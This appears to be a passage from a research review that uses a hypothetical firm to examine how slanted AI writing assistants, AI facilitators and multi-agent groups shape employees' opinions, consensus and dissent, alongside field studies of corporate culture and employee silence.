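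Some studies do report that labelling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments to be less persuasive when the label named AI, particularly when the other label named a human expert. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found an "AI penalty" in how 547 people perceived messages that AI had written or helped to write. But people's opinions of a message don't reliably predict whether it changes their minds. The same review mentions an experiment in which participants thought an adviser less competent after learning that AI had written the advice, yet were just as willing to use it.

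At Brackwater, the distinction should matter most for promises. Suppose the chief executive's memo says that the two service departments keep duplicate stocks of spare parts, and that there will be no further job cuts after the first 40. An engineer can check the claim about spare parts by walking to the storeroom, but has to take the chief executive's word about job cuts. The promise should therefore lose force if AI's role makes the memo seem insincere. The labelling experiments used arguments about public policy, and participants did not have to rely on a sender's word about their own future.

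The experiments also ended after one message or conversation, whereas managers need employees to keep believing them. An AI-written memo could increase support for a merger but make employees less likely to believe the next memo. An experiment would have to follow the same readers and sender through several messages to detect this.

### How an assistant's slant becomes the writer's opinion

At most firms, managers explain the chief executive's announcement to their own teams, often by email, and their writing software may offer to finish their sentences. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, first tested whether such help changes what the writer thinks. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others had a GPT-3-based assistant that the researchers had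 set up to favour one side.

A separate group of 500 people judged the opinions in the posts. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that participants with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with its slant. In a survey afterwards, they were also significantly more likely to say they held that opinion themselves.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments by some of the same researchers, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help. A second group saw AI suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing as they typed, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before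 writing unaided.

Participants who used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote without help. That would be roughly 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, more than the 9.4 points by which persuasive conversations moved people in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. The topics and measures differ too much to compare the results strictly, but the effect is not trivial. The autocomplete also shifted opinions more than the list of arguments did, so it did more than give people new information.

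It is less clear why autocomplete suggestions change writers' opinions. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, or infer their opinion from it, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. About 30% of the participants with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words, and Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that their opinions shifted too. That fits the last explanation best, since they had not put the AI's words into their essays. But some may have paraphrased a suggestion, and they were not a random group, because they chose to reject the AI's help.

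In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant's slant was conservative on some topics and liberal on others. Participants who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote without it did not. Many people already have firm opinions on the death penalty, so the effect does not seem to be limited to obscure subjects.

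Most participants thought that the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the slant before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift in their opinions.

By contrast, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot lost about half of its effect when people read its instructions. This may be because people in a conversation can argue back, whereas people writing an essay are busy composing the next sentence and may treat a suggestion as a convenience. It may also have mattered that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people exactly which position the chatbot would take. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings might work better beside the slanted suggestions, but Ibrahim and colleagues' banner had little effect even though it stayed on screen throughout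 the conversation.

The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing task, so the shift may fade, as the effects of persuasive conversations do. Managers, however, use email software every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effect builds up over months, levels off, or disappears once people get used to the suggestions.

### How assistants make different people's writing more alike

An assistant can also change what people write when no one has deliberately given it a slant, because people who accept a language model's suggestions pick up some of its tendencies. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises several experiments on this. In one, people wrote more favourable reviews with an assistant that leaned towards positive words, and less favourable ones with an assistant that leaned towards negative words. In another, Indian authors who wrote with AI described Indian festivals and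 food in more generic or exotic terms, closer to how a Western writer might.

The same paper describes a study by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays with different language models. The essays were more alike when the model's suggestions were less varied. A firm could therefore reduce the similarity by choosing a model that offers more varied suggestions, although communications departments usually buy such tools to make messages more consistent.

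If every team leader at Brackwater gives the same merger date and redundancy terms, nobody has to find out later that their manager got them wrong. But managers also stop adding details of their own. A team leader writing alone might have mentioned that the merged department will have only one van for the whole of Scotland. An assistant given only the official announcement has no basis for suggesting that detail, and the team leader may not think of it when the draft already reads fluently.

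### When hundreds of managers use one assistant

The following is inference, because these experiments tested people writing separately about public issues, not managers passing on their employer's announcement.

In a firm ten times the size of Brackwater, 500 team leaders might all use the same assistant to explain a reorganisation to their teams. Each would give it the official announcement to work from, so even without a hidden slant, its suggestions would probably share the announcement's optimism. If the experiments are a guide, many team leaders would come to think somewhat better of the plan without realising why. Their opinions would all shift in the same direction, so their errors would not cancel out.

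A small change in what each manager writes could make a large difference to what the firm as a whole hears. Suppose each of 500 team leaders, writing without the AI assistant, has a 1 in 100 chance of noticing and mentioning a flaw in the plan. If they write independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one will mention it. If the assistant cuts each leader's chance to 1 in 1,000, that probability falls to 39%. These figures are invented, but they show why an experiment on individual writers could easily miss the problem, because each person's chance changes by less than one percentage point.

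Employees could also overestimate support for the plan if they take similar reasons from three team leaders for three independent opinions. Senior managers could make the same mistake when they ask their team leaders for an honest opinion. Science News similarly warns, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that many people using one biased model could sway a whole population's position on a policy.

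The effect is likely to be smaller at work. Team leaders know a lot about their own departments and have a personal stake in a reorganisation, so a few suggested phrases may not change their minds as easily as they changed participants' views on fracking. Many would also ask the assistant for a complete draft and skim it, which would weaken the effect if opinions shift because people compose the argument themselves. But their teams might think less of them for this, as Cardon and Coman's participants did of supervisors who left most of the writing to AI.

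Long before AI, head offices gave managers scripts and talking points, which also made messages alike. A manager who reads out a script knows the words are head office's, and the team can usually tell. But a manager who has accepted a dozen suggestions from an AI assistant may regard the result as their own opinion, as most participants in the writing experiments did. To find out whether this difference matters, a firm could randomly give some managers a script and others the assistant, and ask them all in confidence what they think of the plan before and after they pass it on.

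## Experiments on groups of people

In the writing experiments, participants did not see what the others had written. Colleagues do see each other's messages, and they can correct or copy each other, or decide not to be the only one who objects. To measure these effects, researchers have to study whole groups and record what each group decides, how far its members agree and whether anyone dissents. That takes many more people, since 414 volunteers make only 138 groups of three. Many researchers therefore use strangers who meet once in a text chat. These groups are more like a new project team than a department whose members have known each other for years.

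### An AI facilitator in the discussion

Groups often decide badly because each member knows something useful and doesn't mention it. Psychologists recreate this with a "hidden profile" task, in which they divide the facts so that the best option becomes clear only when the members combine what they know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose one of three candidates for a university post. The right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each member had a different sheet, and the table shows how many exceptional ratings each sheet listed for each candidate. Some ratings appeared on all three sheets, so adding up a candidate's three counts would count those ratings more than once.

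| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member's sheet | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second member's sheet | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third member's sheet | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All ratings combined | 4 | 3 | 3 |

In 46 groups, the members discussed the candidates in a chat without help. In another 46, each member had an AI assistant whose messages nobody else could see. In the remaining 46, one AI wrote to the whole group. This AI followed the conversation and stepped in to summarise it, encourage a quiet member, or argue against a choice the group was reaching too quickly. It had no access to the ratings and did not know the right answer.

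Without AI, 32.6% of the groups chose the right candidate. With AI, 56.5% did, whether its messages were private or went to the whole group. The odds of a unanimous vote were 4.1 times higher with private messages and 4.8 times higher with group messages.

Unanimous votes for a wrong candidate also rose, but only slightly. Córdova and colleagues give no separate figure for these votes, but the rise can be inferred because only one set of group counts fits the odds they report.

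| Final vote | No AI | Private messages | Messages to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

The share of groups that agreed on a wrong candidate rose from 17% without AI to 25% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table also suggests that the AI helped groups agree more than it helped them choose well. Of the groups that voted unanimously, 65% were right without AI and 69% with it. The experiment counted a group as right only if all three members chose the right candidate, so a two-to-one vote for that candidate counted as a failure. Members also earned a bonus only if they all chose the best candidate, which gave them a reason to agree.

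There is some evidence that the AI also helped groups find the answer. With messages to the whole group, members mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 without AI. With private messages the average was 1.9. That difference from 1.7 could be due to chance, although those groups spent less of their discussion repeating facts that everyone already had.

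Suppose Brackwater asks committees of three to recommend which repair workshops to close, and gives each committee an AI facilitator. If the results carried over, about four in five committees would be unanimous instead of half. A chief executive might take this as much stronger support for the recommendations, but about three in ten of the unanimous recommendations would be wrong.

According to the theory of private messages, employees have reason to worry about a sender who tells different people different things to get the result it wants. This AI was not trying to produce a particular result, and sending its messages privately did no measurable harm. Participants still preferred an AI that addressed everyone, and rated it significantly higher on seven of eight questions. One person with a private assistant disliked that it "had different responses for every group member".

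A larger experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a city for an international sporting event. In 70 of the groups, an AI facilitator asked quiet members what they knew and kept a list of pros and cons. Those groups mentioned about three more facts, out of a possible 30, than groups without help. In 61% of them, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of the unaided groups. But only 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of the unaided groups and 30% of those with a human facilitator. These differences could be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that the AI improved decisions.

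The results most likely differ because only Córdova and colleagues' groups began with something to argue about. Each sheet in their experiment favoured a different candidate, whereas Alsobay and colleagues wrote every briefing so that the same inferior city looked best. Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator also had no instruction to challenge the group's favourite. In 254 of their 281 groups, all the members afterwards named the same city as the group's decision, though only about a quarter of the groups had chosen the best one.

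If Brackwater's software writes 1,000 tailored memos from one optimistic brief, a team that meets to discuss the merger will resemble the groups that all began with the wrong city. An AI that only makes sure everyone speaks may then add to the discussion without changing its outcome.

### AI agents as members of the group

Firms can also add AI agents to a conversation as participants, rather than as facilitators, who do not vote. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied this with a description game for 24 players. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who compared chatbots with campaign adverts.) In each of 40 rounds, a computer paired the players at random and showed both partners the same abstract figure, made of flat geometric pieces. Each player described it in one sentence and then saw the partner's sentence.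 The more similar the two sentences were, the more the players earned. The human players knew that some partners might be AI, but not how many.

| Share of AI agents | People | AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

A few agents seemed to strengthen agreement, a larger share weakened it, and a large majority restored it. But the two groups with the most agreement settled on very different descriptions of the figure. Players in the group with three agents described it as people tend to, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while those in the group with 18 listed its parts, using words such as "triangle" and "square". The average score for how much a description compared the figure to something in the real world, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell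 from 0.80 with three agents to 0.05 with 18.

These results are less certain than they look. The people and agents in each row add up to 24, the size of one group, so Chen and colleagues must have run only one group for each share of agents. They report that most of the differences in agreement had less than one chance in a thousand of arising by luck. But their significance tests treat the players' descriptions as separate pieces of evidence, although the players had spent 40 rounds copying each other and each group therefore produced one joint result.

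Chen and colleagues' tests show that these five groups ended up at different levels of agreement, but not that the share of AI agents caused the difference, because nobody knows how much two groups with the same share would differ. Similarly, if one class uses a new textbook and another uses the old one, a long exam can establish beyond doubt that the first class knows more, but not that the textbook is the reason, because any two classes differ. To find out, a researcher would need several classes with each book.

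The rise, fall and recovery is also weak evidence on its own. Five numbers in random order would go steadily up or down only once in 60 times, so chance alone would nearly always produce some kind of zigzag. Chen and colleagues also ran another group with 33.3% agents, using a smaller AI model, and its similarity score was 0.73 instead of 0.53. They attribute the gap to the smaller model's inability to keep its descriptions consistent. That is plausible, but with one group of each kind, the gap could equally be ordinary variation between groups.

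Some of their other findings depend less on the number of groups. Before the agents exchanged any messages, their descriptions were far more alike than the people's were, presumably because the agents all ran on the same model. They began as a bloc, like employees whose errors lean the same way. In a questionnaire after the game, people rated their willingness to adopt a sentence about half a point lower on a five-point scale when they thought an AI had written it.

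The six people who played with 18 agents said they agreed less with their group's final description than the people in the group with three agents did. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but their answers fit the pattern Kuran describes, in which people publicly go along with something they don't privately endorse. The same thing could happen at work if staff adopted the phrases of several AI agents in a shared channel to make their work easier.

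### Who keeps talking to whom

AI can also affect who remains in a conversation. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* reports an experiment in which 711 Americans discussed controversial political topics in 80 sessions of 6 to 15 people. They began in chat rooms of three or four. After each of four three-minute rounds, they could stay, move to another room or open a new one.

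In some sessions, the AI followed an instruction to suggest messages that reinforced the user's own opinion "even if it is divisive". In others, it also considered the other participants' opinions and looked for common ground. Participants could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it, and they sent 96% of the suggestions they used without changes.

The researchers measured how closely people's opinions correlated with those of the others in their room. A correlation of 1 would mean that people talked only to those who agreed with them, and 0 would mean that they mixed regardless of opinion. With the conciliatory suggestions, the correlation fell by 0.135 over the session. Without AI, it stayed level or rose slightly. The suggestions that reinforced people's own opinions had no significant effect on the correlation, but the rooms' average opinions moved further apart than without AI.

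Hardly any of this came from people changing their minds, as only 6.4% of participants changed their stated opinion at any point in the session. About a third changed rooms after a typical round, with or without AI, so the suggestions affected where people went more than how often they moved. Friendlier discussion seems to have made it easier to stay with people who disagreed, though the researchers did not vary friendliness separately.

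In later sessions, the researchers just showed people advice to acknowledge others' points and be cooperative. People wrote somewhat friendlier messages, but they mixed no more than without any help. These sessions took place in May 2026, most of a year after the others, so the comparison is less reliable than one between sessions run at the same time.

Although employees can seldom choose their team, they can choose who they have lunch with and which channels they read. If Brackwater's writing assistant helped supporters and opponents of the merger argue their case more forcefully, the two camps might start to avoid each other, even though a staff survey would show the same opinions as before.

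### Allies, majorities and AI voices

People are often more likely to object when someone else is on their side. The psychologist Solomon Asch showed this in experiments he described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). A participant sat with several other people and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and in some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with it in about 37% of those rounds, although people hardly ever made a mistake when alone.

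When just one other person gave the right answer, participants made only about a quarter as many errors. If that person later joined the majority, the errors returned. The number of opponents mattered less than whether they were unanimous. One opponent had almost no effect, and three had nearly the full effect.

The ally in Asch's experiments gave no reasons, and participants could see the lines for themselves, so the ally only showed them that disagreement was possible. If an employer wins over the one person in a team who would have spoken up, others may therefore stay silent even though its message never persuaded them. However, Asch's participants were judging lines among strangers, while employees who disagree with a merger have better reasons to speak and more to lose by speaking.

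More recent experiments use several AI agents in place of Asch's helpers. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The arguments were the same however many agents presented them. When the agents disagreed with the participant, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one did.

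The share of participants who said they felt pressure to agree rose from 3% with one agent to 12% with three and 20% with five. One person compared the five agents to a "high school clique". Participants did not report that more agents made the information more convincing, which makes sense because the agents were splitting one set of arguments. Song and colleagues suggest that five agents pushed so hard that some people resisted. They may be right, but the experiment, with about 30 people in each condition, could also have been too small to detect a real effect.

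In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested how support from some of the agents in a discussion affects a person's opinions. Each of their 127 participants had four rounds of discussion with three agents. On questions of fact, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant, and least when two agents supported the participant and one did not. On questions of value, it mattered less how many agents supported the participant.

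In a third arrangement, the two supportive agents switched sides one after the other, rather like Asch's deserting ally. These participants ended up more confident in their opinions than those whose supporters did not switch. Some took the growing agreement as evidence, but others suspected that somebody had arranged it. Supportive agents provided arguments as well as social support, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

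*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) provides the closest parallel to a colleague who remains unconvinced. An AI tried to persuade 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. Some listened alone, and others listened with a second AI, Yuu, which the first AI was also trying to persuade. When Yuu remained unconvinced, people's attitudes improved 0.36 points less on a five-point scale than those of people who listened alone. When Yuu made small talk with people first and was then persuaded halfway through, their attitudes improved 0.27 points more than those of people who listened alone, but this difference was not statistically significant.

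So there is better evidence that a sceptical companion weakens a persuasive message than that a persuaded one strengthens it. Yuu's scepticism came with objections, which people may have found convincing. At Brackwater, one engineer who remained openly doubtful could similarly reduce a chatbot's effect on the whole team. An experiment that kept employees apart would then overestimate how persuasive the chatbot was.

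### Hearing a message together

Eric Arias's *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (2019) compared people who heard a message alone with people who heard it together, which none of the experiments above did. The message was an audio soap opera that challenged violence against women, and the experiment took place in a small rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico. Some households received the programme on a CD to play at home. Others heard it at a community meeting or over the village loudspeaker, and knew that their neighbours were hearing it too.

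Arias found no evidence that the programme changed the attitudes of people who heard it privately. Among those who heard it publicly, more people rejected violence against women and supported gender equality. They also became more pessimistic about whether the violence would decline, which Arias had not expected.

The content was the same, so the difference must have come from how people heard it. This fits the theory of public messages, in which people respond to what they expect others to do as well as to the information. But people at a meeting may also listen more attentively than at home, and can talk about the programme on the way out, so the result does not prove the theory. The experiment took place in a single community, so a small effect of hearing the programme privately might have gone undetected.

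The result suggests that an employer's announcement at a staff meeting could change what people regard as acceptable even if the same words in 1,000 separate memos would not. It probably applies best to matters on which people are guided by what their colleagues think, such as whether to tolerate bullying or work late. An employee who is finding out their redundancy pay has less need to know that colleagues heard the figure too.

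A year-long experiment in Rwanda is the best evidence that a message can change dissent without changing beliefs. In *Deference, Dissent, and Dispute Resolution* (2009), Elizabeth Levy Paluck and Donald Green describe assigning about a dozen whole communities to one of two radio soap operas. One encouraged people to think for themselves and not to obey authority blindly, and the other was about health. Both sets of communities listened in groups, so the experiment tested the programme's content, not the effect of listening together.

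The programme about authority had little effect on many of the beliefs and attitudes that Paluck and Green measured, but listeners became more willing to express disagreement. At the end of the year, the researchers gave each community a stereo and a set of tapes to share, and observed how its members decided who should look after the stereo and tapes. Communities that had heard the health programme tended to accept a suggestion that a local official should take charge, while those that had heard the programme about authority were more likely to object and to argue for managing the stereo together.

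With so few communities, one unusual discussion could noticeably affect the comparison. But the researchers randomised by community and observed people's behaviour as well as interviewing them, which makes the result more relevant to employers than most surveys. Still, the programme set out to encourage dissent, so the result doesn't show that messages praising loyalty would discourage it to the same extent. It shows only that a researcher who measured beliefs alone might miss such an effect.

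### What one-to-one tests would have missed

In Arias's experiment, the households with CDs were close to a one-to-one test, and a researcher who had studied only them would have concluded that the programme did not work. In Rwanda, a researcher who had only interviewed people about their beliefs would have reached a similar conclusion and would not have recorded the arguments about the stereo.

Other results concern outcomes that only a group can produce, such as unanimity or a change in who talks to whom. The message suggestions changed who talked to whom, but a test that measured opinions would have found almost no effect. Group outcomes are also the ones an employer is most likely to see, because managers cannot observe private opinions but do notice when a meeting agrees or when two departments stop talking to each other.

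By contrast, the effect of extra AI voices can be detected by testing one person at a time, because it depends on what that person sees on the screen. Song and colleagues, Lee and Lee, and Sasaki and Inaba all detected it this way. Researchers could add a measure of it to ordinary persuasion tests fairly cheaply, though they would still not learn how real colleagues respond to one another.

One-to-one tests can therefore underestimate a message's effect, as they would have with the Mexican programme, whose effect appeared only when people heard it in public. They would overestimate the effect if readers later discussed the message with an unconvinced colleague. Nobody can tell from the size of a one-to-one effect which error will occur in a particular firm.

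### Where groups corrected errors

Discussion sometimes corrected mistakes. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, every briefing favoured the wrong city, so almost anyone relying on their own briefing would have chosen it. After ten minutes of discussion, about a quarter of the groups chose the best city, which no member could have identified alone.

The other groups often failed even though they had enough information. If they had added up the good points they mentioned for each city and subtracted the bad ones, 60% of the unaided groups and 63% of those with an AI facilitator would have chosen the best city, but only 31% and 23% did. The city that looked best at the start had an advantage throughout, since what groups said about it was nearly twice as strongly related to their decision as what they said about the best city. Getting people to share what they know is therefore not enough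 if they have already settled on an answer.

Córdova and colleagues' groups did better with AI, perhaps because their members started with different favourites and the AI argued against hasty agreement. Asch's participants also made far fewer mistakes when someone else in the room gave the right answer. In each case, at least one person had a reason to doubt the answer the group was heading for, or had already given a different one.

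None of these groups had to correct false claims by a persuasive AI. The facilitators did not know the answers, and the description game had no right answer. Whether groups can do this matters because the chatbots that were most persuasive in one-to-one tests also made many inaccurate claims. A Brackwater team might quickly reject an invented savings figure if one member had seen the accounts. If all the members had asked the same chatbot, they would be more like the groups whose briefings all favoured the wrong city.

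## Field studies of employers' messages, managed culture and employee silence

Colleagues may work together for years under managers who decide their pay, unlike the participants in most of these experiments. To learn how this affects what people believe and say, researchers have to study real firms by watching meetings, interviewing employees and handing out questionnaires.

People in these field studies have their careers at stake, but researchers can seldom choose who receives which message. If a firm's employees agree with its management, the management may have persuaded them, or the firm may have hired people who already agreed. Employees who disagreed may also have left, or may be afraid to say so. None of the studies below involved language models, so they show how employers influenced belief and dissent without AI.

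### Managing what employees value

Western managers became very interested in their employees' values in the 1980s, partly because Japan's economy had been growing much faster than Western economies. Fleming (2013) recounts in *Down with Big Brother!* that North American and European firms tried to copy the "strong culture" of Japanese companies. Peters and Waterman's influential book *In Search of Excellence* (1982) advised managers to establish shared values so that employees could use their own initiative and still do what the firm wanted.

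In *Design and Devotion* (1992), Barley and Kunda traced American management writing back to the 1870s and found that it had alternated between appeals to shared values and appeals to rational methods.

*Engineering Culture* (Kunda, 2006; first published in 1992) describes the engineering division of a large American technology company that Kunda calls "Tech". Other firms admired and imitated its culture. Kunda observed everyday interactions and company rituals, interviewed employees in depth, and collected the firm's own texts. According to *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, Tech had grown from a few hundred people to tens of thousands. It taught newcomers its formula of hard work, sacrifice and belief in the company through internal publications, trained culture experts and choreographed messages from leaders.

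Kunda calls this normative control, which he defines as directing people's efforts by "controlling the underlying experiences, thoughts and feelings that guide their actions" (quoted in Grugulis, Dundon and Wilkinson, 2000, *Cultural Control and the "Culture Manager"*). Under normative control, employees work hard more because they identify with the company and find the work satisfying than because of pay or the threat of punishment.

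In a 1995 article also called *Engineering Culture*, Kunda says that earlier writers on the company either believed its culture made employees both productive and fulfilled or thought management was trying to take over their minds. Kunda's own account is critical. The sociologist W. Richard Scott, in a comment on Kunda's book, notes that the pressure affected employees who often knew the firm was manipulating them and who mentally kept their distance from its official beliefs.

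That resembles the experiment in which people warned about a slanted writing assistant still moved towards the opinion it was slanted towards. At Tech, however, the pressure also came from colleagues and lasted for years. An ethnography of one firm cannot show how the engineers would have behaved elsewhere. Tech's culture was well known, so it may have attracted people who already liked the idea of giving a lot to their employer.

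### A consultancy with a culture manager

In 1998, Grugulis and colleagues studied a smaller firm, which they call ConsultancyCo. It sold software and services for telephone systems, computing and security, and had grown from twelve friends in 1993 to about 150 people. In 1997 it appointed a "culture manager", whose budget reached £250,000 a year, or about £1,700 per employee.

Most of this money paid for organised fun. The firm took employees and their families away for weekends, and held pub nights, charity events and sports competitions in which the men played and the women dressed as cheerleaders. Twice a year it left two telephone operators in charge of the main office and took everyone else to a hotel. There the owner explained his plans, and the culture manager then ran teamwork exercises, for which staff might dress as sheep. She told the researchers that the firm wanted its people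 to have "a sense of belonging which makes them loyal". The events took place in employees' own time and were voluntary in name, but the firm expected people to come and enjoy themselves.

The firm was trying to preserve the loyalty that its owner had once earned in person. Grugulis and colleagues draw on Richard Edwards, who argued that employees of a very small firm are often loyal to an owner they deal with every day, and that this loyalty fades as the firm grows. The owner of ConsultancyCo was still on first-name terms with everyone, but he could no longer run the firm through daily contact.

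In the researchers' survey, 87% of employees agreed that management regarded employees as its best assets, and 89% said they were fully committed to the company. Even more, 95%, said their colleagues were fully committed, so at least 6% said this of their colleagues but not of themselves. The difference is small and may come from how people understood the questions, but one would expect it in a firm where doubters see everyone else joining in.

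The parties' influence on the other answers is unclear. About 65% of the staff were graduates, the work was interesting and well paid, and the firm paid for many people's professional qualifications. Grugulis and colleagues conclude that recruitment, pay and the design of the work mattered at least as much as culture. The firm was also growing quickly during an economic upturn, so its success may have funded the culture rather than resulted from it. Fear is a less likely explanation for such positive answers, but it would be awkward to write "I am not committed" in a firm where everybody is supposed to have fun.

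Employers with worse jobs to offer have found culture harder to manage. The British bank TSB announced about 5,000 redundancies shortly after it launched a programme to build an "achievement oriented culture". Supermarket checkout operators found the behaviour required by a new culture very stressful. Grugulis and colleagues, who reviewed such cases, report that managers rarely succeed in reshaping shop-floor culture, and that employees seldom believe warm words without more tangible signs of goodwill.

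### Willmott's objection

Hugh Willmott's *Strength is Ignorance; Slavery is Freedom* (1993) argues that a culture programme may be objectionable even if it succeeds. The title adapts the slogans of the dictatorship in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Willmott restates the argument in *Renewing Strength* (2003).

Management chooses core values and gives employees more freedom to decide how to act on them. Employees who accept the values supervise themselves, because they feel anxious, ashamed or guilty when they fall short. The firm calls this autonomy, but employees have no say in the values that limit their choices. Willmott thinks real autonomy requires people to compare competing values and choose between them deliberately, an idea he takes from the sociologist Max Weber. A strong culture makes this harder because it leaves less room at work for expressing other values, or even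 for becoming aware of them. Peters and Waterman describe the choice facing people who disagree: "you either buy into their norms or you get out".

Willmott did not expect such programmes to work as well as their supporters hoped. Employees also have loyalties to families, professions, unions and workmates, and may regard an attempt to change their values as an insult. Many will pretend to agree because it is in their interest. The programme would then have changed what employees say but left their private views largely unchanged.

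Fleming points out that Willmott's 1993 article was theoretical and used little data. Critics complained that it overestimated how well culture programmes control people and ignored how employees resist. Fleming replies that resistance is implied throughout, since nobody would need to suppress other values unless some employees held them. The article helped inspire research on minor forms of resistance, such as joking and complaining, that managers could easily overlook. Fleming also argues that many large firms have since stopped depending on employees' belief in the company.

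Whether a culture programme changes employees' private values or only their behaviour is partly an empirical question, but researchers cannot answer it by observing enthusiastic meetings. They would need to measure employees' values confidentially before and after the programme, preferably comparing them with similar employees who did not take part. Willmott's moral objection would remain either way, and he would be more worried if the programme did change people's values.

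### The case for a shared culture

Norms can help people who work together predict one another's decisions in situations that rules don't cover. *Leading by Leveraging Culture* (Chatman, 2003) defines norms as socially shared standards for judging whether behaviour is appropriate, and distinguishes them from rules. Norms affect how colleagues treat each other, make decisions and solve problems.

Suppose a Brackwater engineer arrives at a hospital pharmacy on a Friday afternoon and finds that the scale needs a part from the warehouse. The firm has no rule on whether the repair can wait until Monday. If everyone at the firm assumes that a hospital never goes without a working scale, the engineer will lend the pharmacy a spare, and the warehouse will expect the call. Head office does not have to approve anything. In the model of public messages, people gain from matching what others do, and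 a shared norm helps them do it.

Charles O'Reilly, a management scholar, describes culture as a form of social control, but a useful one. After comparing strong-culture firms with cults and religious organisations, he concluded that they all build commitment in similar ways. They get people to take part, so that each small commitment leads to another. Leaders use symbols to help members interpret the reasons for their work, fellow members give consistent signals about how to behave, and the organisation rewards people with recognition and approval. Employees may well value much of this. An employee who believes that accurate scales prevent medication errors is probably happier at work than one who thinks they are just selling scales.

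O'Reilly's comparison can show what committed organisations have in common, but people choose to join religious orders and admired companies, often because they already share the beliefs. When Denison and Mishra (1995) wrote *Organizational Culture and Effectiveness*, researchers had seldom developed explicit theories of how culture improves performance or presented evidence that it does. Chatman thinks a culture is effective only if it suits the firm's strategy.

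March's simulation suggests that a shared culture is most likely to help with questions where almost any common answer would do, such as which form to use when handing a job to a colleague. Quick agreement on these has few drawbacks. But when the firm needs to find out whether customers will wait a week for a repair, it benefits from employees who take longer to accept the official view. A culture that makes people loyal to the firm's methods may encourage quick agreement on both kinds of question. An employee who doubts the official view then has to decide whether to say so.

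### Why employees keep concerns to themselves

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued that in many organisations most employees withhold what they know about problems. They wanted to explain why a whole workforce might stay quiet, whereas earlier researchers had usually studied why one person speaks up and another does not.

Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of their article, begins its explanation of employee silence with managers. People dislike criticism, and managers find it especially threatening when it comes from subordinates. Many managers also assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. Managers who think this way tend to make decisions centrally, seldom ask for opinions, and treat objections to a plan as resistance to change. Employees conclude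 that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, and management may then mistake their silence for agreement.

Employees can also exaggerate the danger of speaking up together. Suppose someone at Brackwater criticises the merger in March and misses a promotion in May. Only the promotion panel knows whether the two events are related. By June, people in other departments may have heard that critics don't get promoted. Morrison and Milliken expect such beliefs to spread most easily among people who resemble each other, depend on each other's work and have long worked together.

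Their account is a theory, and the figures they cite are only suggestive. In an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as consulting, finance and advertising. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up at work. Fifteen had kept quiet about the performance of a colleague or boss, 14 about problems in how the organisation worked, and nine about disagreement with a policy or decision. Most people gave more than one reason for their silence.

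| Reason for staying silent | Interviewees (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Being junior, new or inexperienced | 13 |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 12 |
| An organisation closed to upward communication | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
| Belief that it would make no difference | 10 |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 |
| Fear of harming or upsetting someone else | 8 |
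| An unsupportive boss | 8 |

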